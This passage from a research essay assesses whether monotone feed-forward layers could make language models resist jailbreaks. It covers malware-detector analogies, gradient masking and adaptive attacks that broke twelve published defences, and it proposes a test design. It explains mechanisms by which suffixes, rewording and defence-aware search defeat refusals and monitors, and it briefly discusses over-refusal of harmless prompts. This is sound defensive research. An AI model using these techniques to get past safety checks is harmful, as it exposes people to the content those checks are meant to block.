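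| Spam filter, 2006 emails (Fleshman and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails (Fleshman and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.6% |
| Android network (Kouzemtchenko) | 96.7% | 0% | false alarms rose from 0.21% to 0.75% |
| MalSets (Herzog and colleagues) | 96.5% | 0% | F1 fell from 48.1 to 38.4 |

The constraint can reduce accuracy because signs of harmlessness no longer count in a file's favour. The loss varies widely. Kouzemtchenko's network missed 6.29% of malware both with and without the constraint, while the 2006 spam filter lost 14 points of accuracy.

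The 0.6% of files that still got past MalConv did so because of its padding. The network needs inputs of a fixed length, so the software fills the end of a short file with a special value. The network had learned to treat this filler as a slight sign of malware, probably because malicious files in its training data were shorter on average. Appended bytes replaced some of the filler, which lowered one of the features the network used as evidence of malware, even though the attacker had only added to the file.

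### Monotone features and monotone classifiers

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a general condition that rules out such failures. Write $P \preceq P'$ if an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with the changes available to them. Let $\phi$ be the function that measures a program's features and $f$ the classifier that scores them. A detector is robust if a program it flags stays flagged after every such change. Their first proposition is that two properties together are enough for this:

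$$P \preceq P' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(P)\le\phi(P'),\qquad x\le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$

The attacker's changes can only raise the features, and higher features can only raise the score, so the attacker can't lower the score. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, this guarantee holds for changes of any size.

Their second proposition is the converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. The processed feature could simply be the detector's own verdict, which by assumption the attacker can't change from malicious to harmless, so the proposition doesn't help anyone find good features.

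Gimenez and colleagues measured how much the choice of features matters by comparing two sets. One contained 40 features, such as the number of sections in a file, that they chose because attackers can't easily reduce them. The other, EMBER, is a standard set of several thousand. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had flagged. Detection quality in the table is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

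| Network | Features | Detection quality | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 hand-picked | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone | 40 hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone, with a learned first layer | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the hand-picked features, the monotone network had a guarantee that the ordinary one lacked, but it was much worse at detecting malware. With EMBER, it did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as how often each byte occurs in the file's readable text. If the attacker adds text made of other bytes, those proportions fall, and a monotone network that relies on them gives the file a lower score.

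The learned first layer repairs some of this by combining features. An attacker can replace a Windows function called CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises another but leaves their total unchanged, so a monotone classifier can safely use the total. The layer learned such combinations from 1,033 examples of attacks, so it protects against changes like those someone has already found, the same weakness that Cooper and colleagues criticise in safety training.

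### What a jailbreaker can change

In a language model, $\phi$ corresponds to everything that happens before a monotone sublayer receives its readings. Cooper and colleagues prove that their sublayer is monotone, but a guarantee against jailbreaks would also require that no jailbreak lowers those readings.

Cooper and colleagues' examples don't show that monotone layers block the moves jailbreakers make. One example changes a statement that a medication has side effects to say that they are severe and require medical supervision. Cooper and colleagues count the second version as stronger, so a model's response to it should be no less cautious. But someone who adds those words wants the model to take the risk more seriously, which is the opposite of what a jailbreaker wants.

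A jailbreaker can also delete words, replace them, translate them or spread them over several messages. The main restriction is that the model must still understand the request well enough to give a useful answer. This restricts a jailbreaker less than the need for a working program restricts a malware author, because a capable model can understand the same request in many forms. If a new wording lowers the harm reading before that reading reaches the monotone sublayer, the proof gives no protection.

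Some jailbreaks, including most optimised suffixes and many personas, add to the request without changing it. Monotone layers have the best chance of blocking these. In the earlier worked example, a story about a novel raised the framing reading from 0 to 1, and the monotone layer still returned a harm reading of 1.5. But the example assumed that the story did not change the harm reading that the layer received.

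Suppose instead that attention responds to the story by adding $-0.8$ to the harm reading. The residual connection adds this to the hidden state, so the layer receives $(0.2,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$. Multiplying by $W_1$ gives $(0.2,1.2)$, and multiplying by $W_2$ gives $(0.1,0.6)$. Adding the readings that came in gives

$$T(0.2,1)=(0.3,\;1.6)$$

The story lowers the harm reading, and the monotone layer preserves that drop. If the model refuses only when the reading is above 1, it refuses the plain request and answers the one with the story.

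The monotone layer also can't recover what attention removed. Neither entry of $(0.2,1)$ is higher than the matching entry of $(1,1)$, so neither output can be higher. An ordinary layer could learn that a low harm reading inside an elaborate story is more suspicious than a high one, but a monotone layer can't, because it would have to output a higher harm reading when the input reading is lower.

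### Losses outside the feed-forward sublayers

Normalisation can lower the harm reading even if attention doesn't change it. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, for harm, framing and something unrelated. For the plain request, the entries are $(1,0,0)$, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns the harm entry into about 1.41. If a story raises the framing entry to 2, the entries are $(1,2,0)$. Their mean is now 1, so the harm entry becomes 0 after normalisation and the next sublayer receives no sign of harm.

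Attention has a similar problem. Its weights over the tokens add up to one, so giving weight to an added token leaves less for the others. Both operations resemble the byte proportions in EMBER, which fall when an attacker adds something unrelated. MalSets avoids this by using a maximum, which can't fall when items are added.

Herzog and colleagues also tested a partly monotone network by making only the output layer's weights non-negative in an ordinary Android detector. The white-box attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values going into that layer. F1 also fell from 37.5 to 17.5. Making every layer non-negative stopped the attacks but reduced F1 to 13.1. Monotone transformers constrain a different part of the network, but they also leave some steps unconstrained, and an attacker can use those steps to lower the readings.

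In the decomposition by Chen and colleagues, feed-forward sublayers are likewise only one of five sources of the directions that jailbreaks can use. Neither result shows how much real jailbreaks depend on each part of a transformer. Finding that out requires looking inside a model during an attack.

### What happens inside a jailbroken model

In a chatbot, each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so a suffix can't change the hidden states of the request before it. It has to affect what later tokens take from the request. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. When they added an optimised suffix, these heads shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random suffixes had much less effect.

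Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared harmful requests that two Llama models refused with jailbreaks that made the models answer the same requests. Some attention heads in the early layers responded to the plain requests but much less to the jailbreaks, mainly because of the tokens the attacks had added. Other heads, in the middle layers, kept responding strongly even when the jailbreak worked. Intervening on just eight of the early heads made a model answer over 95% of the requests it normally refused, up from zero. Yin and colleagues caution that real attacks may also work in other ways. They concentrated on attention heads, so the role of the feed-forward sublayers remains open.

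A model that answers a harmful request can therefore still contain signs of the harm, which fits the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal described earlier. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three small chat models represented harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's message and refusal mainly at the final special token that the chat software adds after it. Without the added tokens, the Llama 3 model refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96.0%. However, persuasive rewording could make a model represent a harmful request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

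These results make it harder to choose semantic axes. Models often still represent a jailbreak request as harmful but answer it anyway, so an axis for harm would often protect a signal that is already intact. An axis for refusal may not help either, because attention may fail to pass the refusal signal to the final tokens. Neither axis would help much when rewording makes the request seem harmless from the start.

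Monotone sublayers could still help if they learned to turn a surviving harm reading into a strong refusal reading. No other reading could then make the same sublayer subtract from the refusal reading. But the constraint doesn't make a sublayer learn this, because a sublayer that adds nothing is also monotone.

### Losing to a stronger competitor

A model can stop refusing even if its refusal signal never weakens. A spam filter compares one score with a fixed threshold, but a language model uses the softmax function to convert the scores of thousands of possible tokens into probabilities, so each token's probability depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose a response can open only with a refusal, which scores 3, or an answer, which scores 1. Softmax gives the refusal a probability of about 88%. If an attacker raises the answer's score to 5 and the refusal's score stays at 3, the probability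 of a refusal falls to about 12%.

Fleshman and colleagues noticed this problem when they extended their method to images. An attacker can make a network mistake a cat for a potato by adding enough potato features, without removing any of the cat's. Fleshman and colleagues also cite a proof that any non-negative network that ends in softmax has an equivalent network without the constraint, so they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each category. This helped against moderately strong attacks, but stronger ones still defeated the network.

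That proof concerns networks that are non-negative throughout, so it doesn't apply directly to a monotone transformer, but scores still compete in one. In the worked example, the monotone layer turned the plain request into $(1.5,0.5)$ and the framed one into $(1.5,2)$. If the last matrix produces a refusal whenever harm exceeds framing, the model refuses the first request and answers the second, even though their harm readings are equal. To rule this out, developers would have to constrain the steps that turn readings into tokens as well, or base refusal on a separate score with a fixed threshold, much like a safeguard classifier.

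### When context should change the verdict

Even if a developer could make the whole model monotone in harm, this might not be desirable. "How do I kill" sounds alarming until the user adds "a Python process". The longer question contains every word of the shorter one, but a good model should rate it as less harmful. A strictly monotone classifier of words can't lower its harm score when words are added, and such a restriction can reduce accuracy, as it did for the spam filters.

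Models already refuse some harmless questions that sound harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested this with harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set for excessive refusals, and examples such as how to kill the lights in a room. When the models wrongly refused a prompt, their hidden states at the end of the user's text usually resembled those for other harmless requests. By the final special token, they resembled those for harmful requests that the models refused. The models had apparently recognised that the prompt was harmless but refused anyway. A monotone sublayer couldn't use a stronger harmlessness signal to prevent such a refusal.

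Cooper and colleagues reply that attention handles such reversals. At the word "process", attention can combine it with "kill" and lower the harm reading, so the monotone sublayer has nothing to reverse.

But if attention can lower the harm reading because the user is asking about software, it may also lower it because the user falsely claims to be writing a novel. The constraint doesn't help attention tell an honest explanation from a false one, so developers would still rely on training for that. Whether the design makes unjustified reversals rarer depends on how many jailbreaks now rely on the feed-forward sublayers.

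### Monotone safeguard classifiers

The conditions that make monotonicity work for malware detection may be easier to meet in a safeguard outside the model. A safeguard can have a single score and a fixed threshold, and a developer can accept some false alarms without limiting how the main model processes language.

The closest existing method is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It uses an ordinary filter that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs this filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the system treats the prompt as harmful. When an attacker has added a suffix within the limit, one of the versions is the original request. If the filter catches 95% of harmful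 requests on their own, erase-and-check must catch at least 95% of them with such suffixes, whatever tokens the attacker chose. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* proves this for any filter and any chosen maximum length.

Without a length limit, the verdict would be fully monotone as a user adds text to the end, since no later text could clear a prompt that the filter had already flagged. But removing the limit would cause more false alarms. If the filter flags "How do I kill", the system would also block the question about a Python process. And if an attacker rewords the request, the filter may not flag any of the shortened versions.

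A text version of MalSets could score each passage separately and keep the highest values. Harmless passages then couldn't dilute a harmful one, though words added inside the harmful passage still might. An attacker could also split a harmful request across passages so that none looked harmful on its own. Anthropic's developers faced attacks of this kind and got better protection by judging the prompt and answer together, an approach that conflicts with scoring each passage separately.

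Combining harm scores over a conversation doesn't reveal harm that the individual scores miss. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a running total of how harmful each message seems. A higher score for one message can never lower the total, so the monitor is monotone in those scores. Of 6,000 conversations with persona and role-play attacks, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of those. It raised false alarms in 15.1% of the others. *Breaking the Assumptions* attributes the failure to polite messages whose harm lies in the framing they build together.

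The argument is stronger for classifiers that check answers. Useful instructions for a weapon have to contain certain information in some form, much as malware has to contain working code. An attacker can ask the model to surround this information with harmless text, but that padding would not lower a monotone classifier's harm score. Anthropic's earlier answer classifier had a limited version of this property, because once it stopped an answer, no later text could reverse the decision. But text before the harmful part could still influence its score, and an attacker could ask the model to encode the answer.

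Nobody appears to have published a test of a monotone classifier on jailbreaks. Such a test should try jailbreaks that add text separately from those that change it. For additions, testers could follow *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), which tests automated judges by surrounding an unchanged harmful text with greetings, an educational preface or a fictional setting. For changes, they could use paraphrases, translations and ciphers. A monotone classifier should do well on additions almost by design, so its results on changed text and its false alarms on prompts like those in XSTest would show whether it is useful.

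### A direct test of cancellation

Researchers could learn a good deal about monotone layers inside the model without building a monotone chatbot. They could collect requests that an ordinary safety-trained model refuses in plain form but answers after a jailbreak. They could then use Arditi and colleagues' method, which measures how much each component adds to a direction, to find where the harm and refusal readings drop.

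The researchers could then intervene at the final token of the jailbroken prompt. Wherever a feed-forward sublayer adds less to a reading than it did for the plain request, they would restore the amount it added for the plain request and leave attention unchanged. If the model again refused a large share of jailbreaks, including reworded ones, feed-forward sublayers would be an important part of the problem. The researchers would also need to show that the readings were still intact when they entered those sublayers, because otherwise the sublayers might be passing on an earlier loss rather than cancelling a signal. If both results held, a monotone model would be worth training and attacking.

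If refusals returned only after the researchers restored attention's contribution, the constraint would be in the wrong place. They should also run the intervention on harmless prompts, such as questions about Python processes, because restoring a refusal signal is of little use if the model starts refusing those too.

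## Whether the gains would survive adaptive attacks and larger models

Even a constraint in the right part of the network may fail once attackers know about it. Many defences have looked strong against existing attacks and then failed against attacks designed for them. Cooper and colleagues tested monotone layers with HotFlip, which needs useful gradients, but didn't adapt the attack to the new layers. They also tested only one small model.

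### Gradient masking

HotFlip may have failed against the monotone model because of gradient masking, in which an attacker's gradients become useless while damaging changes still exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine-learning conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other one partly.

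The gradients had failed for several reasons. Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, so the attackers ran the network unchanged but calculated the gradient as if that step were smooth. For example, if a defence cleaned up each picture before classifying it, they could calculate the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. Other defences altered each picture at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

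Two defences showed no sign of masking, and both used adversarial training. The better one still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, so strong attacks don't defeat every defence.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- attacks that take a single step work better than attacks that take many;
- black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks;
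- random search finds damaging changes that gradient attacks miss;
- allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful;
- the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

### Twelve published defences, attacked again

Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

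| Defence | Approach | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks trusted text with special symbols | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against injections | 100% |
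| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter suspicious text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether a text disrupts a secret task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | runs the system again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often than adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can make an AI assistant misuse its tools. When Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate was as low as 1%.

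Most of the successful attacks worked by trial and error. In one method, a language model proposed an attack, received a score and feedback, and tried again, while reinforcement learning adjusted its weights. The model also received the part of the defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. Against Data Sentinel, it failed almost completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them.

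Knowing a defence's design could make attacks much more successful. MELON flags an attack if the system takes the same action even when asked only to summarise a text. When the search took this check into account, it soon found attacks that were inactive during summarising, and its success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people collectively broke every defence on a selected group of tests, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Finding new attacks may also take less human effort in future, since *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research can discover state-of-the-art attack algorithms.

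These results don't show that a monotone model would fail. None of the 12 defences constrained the network's layers, and ten of the tests involved prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much computing power that would take. A defence that takes a lot of computing power to break may still be useful.

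These results do show that a low success rate against a standard attack is weak evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used one only against RPO. HotFlip, the only attack that had much effect in the monotone experiment, is a gradient attack. An adaptive attack usually means one that takes account of the defence. Cooper and colleagues call HotFlip "adaptive", but although it chooses different swaps for each article, they applied it in the same way to all three models.

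### An earlier defence based on saturation

Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotone layers weaken HotFlip because some of their units saturate, meaning they reach the flat part of their function. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) had already tried to protect image classifiers by pushing their units into saturation. They reported that these networks resisted several gradient attacks, including some with many steps.

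Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a similar network and found that every entry of its gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the pictures. The attack they used changes a picture in the direction of the gradient, so it left these pictures unchanged, and the network classified them as well as before.

Brendel and Bethge then made the gradient usable again by calculating it with less steep S-shaped functions. They used this gradient to alter the picture and gave the result to the unmodified network, whose accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a version with ReLU units, which needed a similar correction near the output, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They couldn't confirm that their attack would break the original networks because they didn't have the code.

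A monotone layer can't fail in quite this way, because part of the gradient always bypasses the saturated units. HotFlip would still have a gradient to use, but that gradient would leave out much of the effect those units could have. If replacing a token pushed a unit off the flat part of its function, the gradient wouldn't reflect the change, and HotFlip might miss the most damaging swaps.

Saturation can also make a network genuinely robust, if its units stay flat over the whole range of changes an attacker can make. Measuring gradients wouldn't distinguish this from masking, so researchers would have to search for damaging swaps without relying on gradients.

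### What a monotone layer does to a change

The mathematics of the layer gives another reason to doubt that monotonicity itself reduced sensitivity. As before, let $T(s)=s+g(s)$ be the readings after the layer, and suppose an attacker changes the incoming readings by $d$. If no entry of $d$ is negative, then $g(s+d)$ is at least as large as $g(s)$ in every entry, so

$$T(s+d)-T(s)=d+\big(g(s+d)-g(s)\big)\ge d$$

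The layer prevents a rise in one reading from lowering another, but every reading that rises before the layer rises by at least as much after it.

Likewise, if an attacker lowers some readings and raises none, each reading falls by at least as much after the layer as before it. In the example where attention responded to a story about a novel, the attack lowered the harm reading from 1 to 0.2 before the layer and from 1.5 to 0.3 after it. The monotone layer increased the drop from 0.8 to 1.2, whereas an ordinary layer could have learned to reduce it.

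A monotone layer can, however, shrink a change that raises some readings and lowers others. Suppose there are two readings and $g$ adds half of each to the other. If an attacker changes the readings by $(1,-1)$, then $g$ changes by $(-0.5,0.5)$, and the layer's output changes by only $(0.5,-0.5)$. Replacing one word with another probably has mixed effects like this, so monotone layers may have damped some of HotFlip's swaps. But the sign constraint doesn't force them to, and ordinary layers can learn to do the same.

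The number of semantic axes could matter too. A monotone layer reads the hidden state only through its axes, so any change that leaves every axis reading the same passes through unchanged. With ten axes, a swap could move T5-small's 512-entry hidden states in 502 independent directions without a feed-forward sublayer responding. An ordinary sublayer could amplify changes in those directions. A model with few axes might therefore be less sensitive regardless of the signs of its weights, but the number of axes used in the experiment is unknown.

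### Controls the monotone experiment lacked

The monotone model differed from the baseline in its newly initialised sublayers, fixed axes and longer warm-up as well as in its monotonicity, although Cooper and colleagues write that their results isolate "monotonicity itself as a causal factor".

The most important missing control is a model with the same new sublayers, axes, near-zero initialization and training schedule, but with weights that can take either sign. If HotFlip also succeeded against this model about 19% of the time, the improvement would have come from replacing the sublayers rather than from making them monotone.

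Without any new training, researchers could also test the monotone model on the same articles altered with the swaps that HotFlip found for the ordinary model. If these swaps did more damage than the ones HotFlip chose using the monotone model's own gradients, that would be a clear sign of masking. The paper's methods mention measuring how well universal triggers transfer between models, but its results include no figures for this.

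A more demanding test would use a gradient-free attack that tries many replacements at each position, measures the actual loss for each and keeps the most damaging one. Researchers should also allow more than five swaps. The attack's success rate against the monotone model should rise steadily towards 100% as the limit grows. If it levels off early, they should suspect a flaw in the attack.

Finally, the experiment had no comparison with random swaps. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using 300 Wikipedia passages on four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. Wherever HotFlip replaced a token, they also tried a random token in the same position.

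| Smallest GPT-2 model | Loss with up to 5% of tokens replaced | Loss with up to 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.52 |
| HotFlip | 5.38 | 11.03 |

HotFlip did more damage than random replacement on all six models. But on the smallest GPT-2, random tokens produced about 61% of HotFlip's increase in loss at the lower rate and 65% at the higher one. Many of the successful attacks on the ordinary T5-small may likewise have worked with random words. If so, the monotone model might be better at ignoring noise in general, which is useful but is little evidence that it can resist an attacker.

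These shares don't carry over directly to summarisation. Five swaps in a 500-token article change only 1% of it. Chan and colleagues also appear to have measured the loss on the altered text, so failing to predict the odd words raised the loss. For T5-small, the loss covered only the summary, which the attacker didn't change.

Chan and colleagues also found that HotFlip's strength depends heavily on how many candidates it tests. With 30% of tokens open to replacement, testing 100 candidates at each position gave an average loss of 11.65, while using only the top-ranked candidate gave 8.91, not much above the 8.52 for random tokens. Cooper and colleagues describe an attack that takes the top-ranked replacement without testing alternatives. It may have been stronger than this comparison suggests, because it chose the five positions with the largest gradients, whereas Chan and colleagues chose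 positions at random. Still, a version that tested multiple candidates would be a much fairer challenge.

### What a monotone network can represent

A small summariser may do well enough with restricted sublayers, but a larger, general chatbot may need functions that those sublayers can't represent.

The restriction is most severe with ReLU. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, so its slope never decreases as its input rises. ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, as does applying ReLU to the result. A network made only of these steps is therefore convex, however many layers it has.

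Such a network can't represent a response that rises quickly and then levels off. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the square root as an example. Between 0 and 1, any monotone ReLU network must be wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere, because it can only compute convex functions. The square root is furthest above the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ at $x=1/4$, where the gap is $1/4$. A convex function can do no better than this line moved up by half the gap, which leaves an error of $1/8$ at both ends and at $x=1/4$.

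A useful refusal signal might need to rise sharply at the first clear sign of harm and then change little as more signs appear. If Cooper and colleagues used ReLU, a monotone sublayer couldn't add such a signal.

Runje and Shankaranarayana overcame the convexity limit in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023). As Sartor and colleagues describe it, the method divides each layer's units among ReLU, a mirror image of ReLU that is flat for positive inputs, and an S-shaped function. The S-shaped units allow the network to approximate any continuous monotone function.

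The method also allows partial monotonicity, according to the summary in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025). A developer can choose which inputs should raise the output, which should lower it and which can do either. In a language model, the sublayer could then lower its harm reading when the context showed that a request was harmless. But an attacker could also lower the reading by supplying a false context.

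Sartor and colleagues showed that the S-shaped units may be unnecessary. Combining ReLU with its mirror image gives a function with two flat sides:

$$\max\big(0,\;\min(\alpha x-0.5,\,0)+1\big)$$

For positive $\alpha$, this function is 0 when $\alpha x$ is below $-0.5$, 1 when it is above 0.5, and rises in a straight line in between. As $\alpha$ grows, the function approaches a step. They prove that four layers of non-negative weights can fit any monotone set of data points if the functions between the layers are flat on alternate sides.

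Four layers of weights that are all zero or negative also work with ordinary ReLU. A layer with negative weights turns larger inputs into smaller outputs, and the next such layer restores the original order. The reversal also switches which side of the ReLU is flat, so the network can flatten out at both low and high inputs without a second activation function.

The number of layers inside each sublayer matters as well. Cooper and colleagues cite a theorem that monotone networks can approximate any continuous monotone function, but that theorem needs many layers, and the form of $g$ they write out has only two layers of weights. Mikulincer and Reichman give a simple case that defeats two layers when each unit either fires or stays silent:

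| Input | Required output |
|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 0 |
| $(0,2)$ | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 |

None of these inputs is at least as large as another in both entries, so a monotone function may produce these outputs. If the first entry measures how much chemistry a request contains and the second measures how much anger, a developer might want a warning when both are present but not when only one is.

A unit with non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that fires at $(1,1)$ must also fire at $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$. If $w_1$ is at least as large as $w_2$, then $2w_1$ is at least $w_1+w_2$, so the unit fires at $(2,0)$. Otherwise it fires at $(0,2)$. The warning outputs for the two harmless requests must therefore add up to at least the output for the dangerous one, so at least one of them is half that output or more. Mikulincer and Reichman report that two-layer networks with S-shaped activation functions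 also fail to approximate some monotone functions, however many units they have.

A transformer can partly avoid these limits because it stacks many sublayers, with unconstrained attention between them. The next sublayer may provide the missing depth, and attention can bend a response downwards or subtract one reading from another. But the constraint gives less protection the more the model relies on attention to do this.

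### What the lower bounds imply

Being able to represent a function doesn't mean doing so efficiently. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of $d$ inputs that an ordinary network can approximate with a number of units that grows as a power of $d$. A monotone network needs at least

$$e^{d^{\alpha}}$$

units for some positive $\alpha$, even if it may be wrong by almost 1/2. They start from a famous result about circuits without NOT gates, convert it into one about networks whose units fire or stay silent, and extend it from zeros and ones to all inputs between them.

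Negative weights can therefore be extremely useful even when the desired function is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. An ordinary network can subtract and cancel in intermediate steps and still compute such a function, which conflicts with the idea that cancellation is only a source of brittleness.

The theorem concerns one function, built from a graph problem, and a fully monotone network. Nobody has shown that answering questions or recognising harm requires a similar function, so the theorem doesn't predict how a monotone chatbot would perform. It also doesn't give a value for $\alpha$, so we can't use it to calculate how many units a network with 512 inputs would need.

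Another of their results may matter more in practice. A monotone network of this kind sometimes needs $n$ units in its first layer to fit $n$ data points, while an ordinary two-layer network usually needs only about $n/d$. If a large model's feed-forward sublayers have to store many unrelated associations, monotone versions might have to be much wider.

### Beyond 60 million parameters

The published monotone result covers only T5-small, and Cooper and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The monotone model's final loss was 0.33 higher than the ordinary model's. Because the loss is the average negative log probability of the correct tokens, the ordinary model gave those tokens about 1.4 times as much probability on average. The summary scores barely reflected this difference. Results from one model size can't establish whether the gap would shrink in a larger model with spare units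 or grow as the tasks became harder.

Training could also become harder. Sartor and colleagues point out that S-shaped activation functions slow training when their units saturate, and that non-negative weights make saturation more likely if their starting values are poor. Saturated units might make gradients less useful to an attacker, but they also weaken the gradients developers use for training. ReLU avoids much of this problem but brings back the convexity limit. Alternating ReLU with its mirror image looks like a better starting point for a large monotone model.

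Other constraints have had mixed effects on model performance. Tight Lipschitz bounds nearly halved the accuracy of a 145-million-parameter model, while ASIDE's rotated vectors mostly preserved the usefulness of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Neither result is much evidence about how sign constraints would perform. Howe and colleagues also found that scale alone doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

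Chan and colleagues found that HotFlip still did more damage than random replacement on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is larger than T5-small. Researchers could therefore repeat the existing comparison at that size before attempting a full jailbreak test.

### A test on a model that refuses

A convincing test would use a chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests. Olmo 3 would be a reasonable choice, since other researchers could repeat its published safety training after replacing the sublayers. They would need four versions:

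| Feed-forward sublayers | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the same extra training | provides the baseline |
| New design, weights of either sign | shows the effect of replacing the sublayers |
| New design, monotone, with axes for harm and refusal | tests the proposal |
| New design, monotone, with random axes | shows whether the meaning of the axes matters |

The researchers should train each version at least three times, since a single run may be unusually good or bad. They should publish the axes and the function inside $g$, and measure how many units are flat. Before any attack, all four versions should refuse about the same share of plainly worded harmful requests and answer about the same share of harmless ones that sound dangerous. The versions should also do equally well on ordinary tasks, because a model that has become worse at chemistry will give fewer useful answers about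 weapons, and a judge could mistake this for robustness.

The researchers should start with fixed jailbreaks and score those that only add text separately from those that reword or encode the request. They should next run GCG, both in its usual form and in a version that makes any S-shaped functions less steep when calculating gradients, as Brendel and Bethge did. They should try every string that works on one version of the model against the other three. They should then use search and reinforcement learning, which don't need gradients, and give the attacking model a full description of the monotone design. Human attackers should get the same description and a reward for success.

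The researchers should attack every version with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing power. They should report success rates at several budgets, because a constraint that makes jailbreaks take ten times as many attempts or as much computing power would be valuable even if all of them eventually worked. With 200 harmful requests per version, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50% would be about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect an improvement close in size to the one reported for T5-small.

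Human reviewers should check samples of both the answers that automated judges count as harmful and those they don't. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. For this reason, they checked their successful attacks by hand.

The comparison between the monotone version with meaningful axes and the version with unrestricted signs matters most. If the two fail equally often, the sign constraint adds nothing. If the monotone version does better against GCG but loses that lead against borrowed strings or gradient-free search, the gain was probably gradient masking. If it keeps a clear lead against every kind of attack while being equally useful, monotonicity makes jailbreaks harder at that size, and researchers would have good reason to fund a larger model.
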